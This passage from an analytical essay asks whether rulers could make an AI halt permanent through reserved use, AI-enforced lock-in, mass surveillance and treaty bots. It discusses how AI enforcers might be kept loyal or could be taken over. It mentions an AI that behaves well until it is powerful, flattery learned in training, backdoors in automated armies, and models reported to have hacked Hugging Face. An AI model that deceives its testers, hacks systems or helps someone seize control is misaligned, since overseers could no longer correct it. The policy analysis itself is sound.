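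A country that tried to keep AI for itself would be in greater danger. Patell and Guest warn that rivals who expected the United States to gain decisive power might attack before it did, even at the risk of nuclear war. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while continuing to restrict China's supply of chips. Chinese leaders could read that as a request to accept permanent second place, which is how the Soviet Union seems to have read the Baruch Plan.

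Companies can practise reserved use as well. Willison (2026) complained in June that Anthropic used its top model for its own frontier research while trying to stop others from doing the same. He suggested the reverse rule, in which the leading laboratory may not use its best model to build better AI but everyone else may. This would stop the leader from pulling further ahead. It would not necessarily keep the frontier from advancing, as Willison thought it would, because a competitor could use the model to build a better one. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small step towards such a rule.

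The main practical weakness of reserved use is that the people who run the models could leak them. Suppose that 50 people can copy the weights, and that each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking them in any year. The chance of a leak within 25 years is then about 71%. With 1,000 such people, it is about 63% in the first year alone. These numbers are invented, and a leaked model goes out of date, but rulers who wanted AI to be useful across a whole government would find it hard to limit access to a few people.

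Reserved use also offers little to a ruler who fears AI itself, because a model can cause harm without being released. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release.

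## Could rulers use AI to make the halt permanent?

Rulers who kept some AI for themselves could use it to catch anyone else using AI. If AI enforced the ban well enough, the result might be lock-in, in which nobody inside a society can change an arrangement of power or values any longer. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues in detail that lock-in will become possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The paper argues that an institution with AGI could pursue a fixed goal for millions of years. A halt needs to last only about 25 years to count as durable, so the argument could hold for a halt even if it is badly wrong about the distant future.

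Past halts ended when rulers died or fell and their successors wanted something else, when officials disobeyed, when rulers did not know what people were doing, or when outsiders forced a change. Totalitarian states have fallen for similar reasons. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual causes.

### Why totalitarian states ended

Totalitarian governments try to control nearly everything their subjects do and think. They have probably had stronger means of suppression than any other rulers, yet the main ones did not last long. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks they could have lasted much longer ("The Totalitarian Threat", in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008).

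Nazi Germany fell after less than thirteen years because it lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and Caplan points out that communist rule was very secure while they were starving millions of people. Communist rule softened when their successors no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth for it. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands. In Caplan's view, the Soviet leadership could have avoided the collapse under Gorbachev by considering only hard-liners for his job.

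The successors had doubts partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials saw this most clearly because they were the ones who travelled. A state can cut itself off, as North Korea has, but it then learns little from others and may become too weak to defend itself. A ruling elite that banned AI while a neighbour kept using it would face the same choice, and its heirs would see the benefits they were missing.

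Caplan therefore thinks totalitarian rule would last longest if there were no other countries. He estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries never falls, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. He admits that these numbers are guesses.

### Death, disloyalty and bad information

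Software does not age, so AI systems could keep enforcing a policy after the people who chose it had died. AI might also speed up medicine enough to keep the rulers themselves alive, and Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if they had stayed in perfect health. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer, presumably because most lose power in other ways first. An ageless ruler would therefore do less to prolong a halt than an AI system that kept enforcing it under any ruler.

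Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can abandon or overthrow him. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, warn that drones, robots and AI administrators could replace these people and always follow his orders. Replacing officials could also reduce corruption. In Fuzhou, officials disguised how much electricity a Bitcoin company was using. Software that read the meters could not have been bribed to do this, though its technicians might have been.

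AI could also let rulers watch people much more closely. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version, in which everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings as they arrived and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who could question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom was thinking of inventions that would let almost anyone destroy a city, and he argued that only policing of roughly this strength could stop every attacker. It would have to cover every country, because attackers could work in any state that refused to watch its people. He did not say whether governments should build such a system, and he acknowledged that it could protect despots from rebellion.

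The tags would catch violations that data-centre inspectors would miss. Someone could run a published model on a laptop silently and offline, but the tag's camera, worn around his neck, would capture the screen.

Bostrom calculated that watching everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world output if the price per person fell to about $140 a year. Finnveden and colleagues consider a more demanding version, in which an AI system as capable as a human watches each person constantly. In 2022, renting eight AI chips, which together probably had at least as much processing power as a human brain, cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. Computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade, so the 625-fold fall needed to reach $140 would take 11 to 36 years at those rates. Smaller models could do much of the watching sooner, but a halt that stopped the development of better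 chips would slow the fall in price.

Caplan doubts that better surveillance would have prolonged totalitarian rule. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The threat to the regime came from senior party members who hid their doubts. Cameras would not reveal such people, though Caplan thinks brain scans or genetic tests might one day. Surveillance probably matters more for enforcing a ban on a technology than for staying in power, because a secret user breaks the ban even if he is no threat to the government.

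Rulers also need honest reports from their own officials. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Caplan notes that people under such rulers are afraid to report bad news. An AI system has no career to protect, so it might report more honestly. But if its developers trained it to please the ruler, it could learn to flatter him as officials do.

### Outsiders with AI of their own

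AI would help rulers least against foreign enemies, because they might have it too. Finnveden and colleagues give Japan's rearmament after 1853 as an example of how outsiders can upset a stable state. Perfectly loyal soldiers would not have solved the shogun's problem, since the American ships that arrived that year would still have had better guns.

Rivals that had already agreed on a halt might use AI to hold each other to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could build the terms of a treaty into their automated armies, or give enforcement to "treaty bots", AI systems that act as a third party. Such a treaty could stay in force even if both countries came to regret it, so a new president could not simply abandon it. But each country would have to make sure the other had no second army outside the agreement.

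### How an institution might last for millions of years

Finnveden and colleagues build their case from several claims.

1. People could store a goal as one or more AI minds that can judge new cases, which a written rule cannot do.
2. With enough time and effort, developers could build AI systems that loyally pursue that goal.
3. The institution could keep the goal from drifting. For an important decision it would start up fresh copies of the original AI, give each the facts in a different order and compare their answers. It would also reset working systems often and have other systems supervise them.
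4. Copies in many places would let the institution survive disasters and replace whatever hardware it lost.
5. If the institution had uncontested military and economic dominance, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from overthrowing it.

The claims about storage, loyalty, drift and disasters are technical, and they could be true of an institution with rivals. But a rival could still destroy it, so the conclusion that it would last also depends on dominance. Finnveden and colleagues consider an arrangement that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up. They argue only that this is feasible and say little about how likely it is.

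Copying protects stored data very well. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a vote among five is wrong about once in 100,000. The risk from natural disasters is also small. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance of a natural catastrophe ending human civilisation is about 1 in 10,000 per century, or about 1 in 40,000 over 25 years. They are less certain about loyalty and drift.

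A halt would need only part of the scheme. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant group could begin with enough stability for a few decades and add more later. The goal could also be narrow, such as their example of a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. The AI could decide some borderline cases differently from how its makers would have, as long as it stopped the flagrant violations.

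### Winning the race in order to stop it

Very fast progress might give rulers the dominance they would need. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. A country or company with a small lead could then turn that lead into lasting control, for instance by building an automated army before anyone else could respond.

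At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. But followers would speed up too, and the lead might shrink. Caplan thought it highly implausible that anyone could monopolise an AI breakthrough for long enough to subjugate the rest of the world. So far, open-weight models have followed the leading models after only a short lag, which supports his view. MacAskill is not confident about such outcomes either. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how much is still undecided, will fall by about a third this century.

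The lock-in scheme needs AI that can replace soldiers, police and factory workers, and nobody has built that yet. A group that stopped AI development in December 2026 would never get it. To make a halt permanent, the group would first have to win the race it wanted to stop, and accept its dangers in the meantime.

Weaker AI could still help rulers enforce a halt. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different kinds of government and found that the features that enable authoritarian control do not necessarily require highly accurate or advanced AI. Current models could probably search power records and satellite images for hidden data centres. But people would have to make the arrests, so the ruler would still depend on their loyalty.

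### Enforcing a halt with AI means using AI

A government that uses AI to monitor its population for forbidden AI has deployed AI on an enormous scale. This is reserved use, no matter how few of its subjects ever use a chatbot. If the world had ten million AI chips and used them only to monitor its eight billion people, each chip would have to cover 800 people.

Surveillance would also sustain the chip industry, because chips wear out and the group would have to keep making new ones. A later ruler could then return AI to the public as easily as under any other form of reserved use.

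The idea of using AI to hold back AI predates today's models. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) proposed an "AI Nanny", slightly more intelligent than people and equipped for surveillance. It would delay much more advanced AI until people understood how to build it well, or prevent it forever. *Narrow AI Nanny* points out that a superintelligent nanny would raise all the same problems of control. It instead proposes a system made of narrow AI, which is good only at particular tasks. That would be safer, but narrow AI could replace fewer people, and those still needed could take bribes or change their minds.

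Rulers could use AI to enforce a permanent ban on developing more advanced models without contradicting themselves, whereas a ban on all AI use would also forbid the AI that enforced it. Finnveden and colleagues note that the enforcing AI might not understand what a more capable system was doing, so the institution relying on it might have to prohibit all AI better than its own.

### Would the enforcers obey?

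AI systems enforcing the halt would have to be capable enough to run a police force and obedient enough to trust with one. MacAskill and Moorhouse say there is no widely agreed solution to alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Testers can correct bad behaviour that they notice, but an AI system that understood this could behave well until it had enough power that it no longer needed to. Grey and Segerie (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025) stress that an AI system can pursue the wrong goals even when its developers meant well. They cite an index from summer 2025 in which no AI company scored above a D for its planning against existential risks. Two OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, and a government could not safely put systems like them in charge of its weapons.

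Finnveden and colleagues reply that lock-in needs only an easier version of alignment, because the AI would not have to be smarter than people. A dominant institution would also have no competitors to keep up with, so it could spend years testing and studying each system. This is a reasonable answer for an institution that is already dominant, but a group still racing for dominance would not have that much time.

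*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. An AI system doesn't fear punishment, so a government cannot deter it as it would a soldier, and "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in the human sense. The paper also predicts that AI will put many citizens out of work and turn them against the government. A halt would reduce the danger from unemployment, because most firms would have no AI to replace workers with, but the government would still be unable to deter the AI systems it kept.

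Using AI to enforce a halt makes the least sense for rulers who fear AI itself, because they would have to arm the technology they fear.

### Who would give the orders?

Perfect obedience would create a different problem, since the group would have to agree on whom the systems obey. If any member could change the systems' instructions alone, he could turn them against the others. If every change needed everyone's consent, one member could block the correction of a serious mistake. The janissaries had to act together and find allies to depose Selim III, but someone who secretly controlled an automated army might not need allies.

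MacAskill and Moorhouse list ways to seize such an army, including hidden backdoors, instructions planted by insiders, and cyberattacks. A successful cyberattack would be worse than an ordinary military defeat, because the attacker would take control of the army as well as disarm the defender. If the United States and China shared an enforcement system, each would have to believe that the other had hidden nothing in it, and neither could easily prove that it hadn't.

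Finnveden and colleagues suggest that parties who disagree could build their compromise into AI systems they design together, and give those systems the power to enforce it. Nobody would have to give the systems orders later. But the parties would have to foresee the important disputes, and each would have to accept that it could not take back control.

### Shared flaws and shifting rules

Majority voting corrects only independent errors. A thousand copies of one model probably share most of its flaws, so all of them may make the same mistake. Finnveden and colleagues accept that error correction cannot stop a goal from changing as a system learns, and would rely on supervision and testing to catch such changes. When they discuss how the institution could resist its enemies, they are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do more damage in a world with centralised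 power.

The rule's meaning could also drift. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill compares basing institutions on AGI to replacing the Supreme Court as the interpreter of the American Constitution. An AI judge that remembered exactly what a rule's makers wanted might keep the rule's meaning steadier than a series of human judges would.

A ban on AI would be hard for such a judge to apply. Suppose that engineers in 2052 build a device that designs medicines and works unlike any computer of 2027. A judge preserved from 2027 would have to learn 25 years of science before it could decide whether the device counted as AI, and what it learned might change its view of the rule. Finnveden and colleagues' last resort is to stop technological progress altogether so that no unfamiliar case arises, but that would suppress far more than AI.

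There is also no direct evidence that lock-in by AI would work, because nobody has built such an institution. Holden Karnofsky, who had relied on lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history, admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) that his account was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but it is still an argument about machines that do not exist. Some objections matter only over very long periods and would not affect a government that wanted a 25-year halt. For example, Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that even a power that dominated the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

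### A halt that people enforce by themselves

A full halt would have to do without AI enforcers, so it would keep the weaknesses of human enforcement. Inspectors would retire, some officials would take bribes, and new leaders could cancel the policy. Secret users would also be harder to find, because no government could afford to have people watch everyone's screens. If each watcher worked eight hours a day and monitored ten people, a country of 100 million would need 30 million watchers for coverage around the clock, before allowing for weekends.

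Using people rather than AI to enforce a halt has some advantages. Officials can refuse orders they think are wrong, which weakens a halt but also limits what a tyrant can do with it. The rulers would not have to solve alignment or agree on who commands an automated army, and they could close the chip factories.

Some restrictions on technology, including the ban on hostile weather modification, have lasted more than 25 years without any help from AI. But few governments were eager to break that ban, and AI offers far more to anyone who cheats. The enforcers of a full halt would also be at a disadvantage because they would have no model of their own, while anyone who had kept a capable one could use it to plan, hide and attack computer systems.
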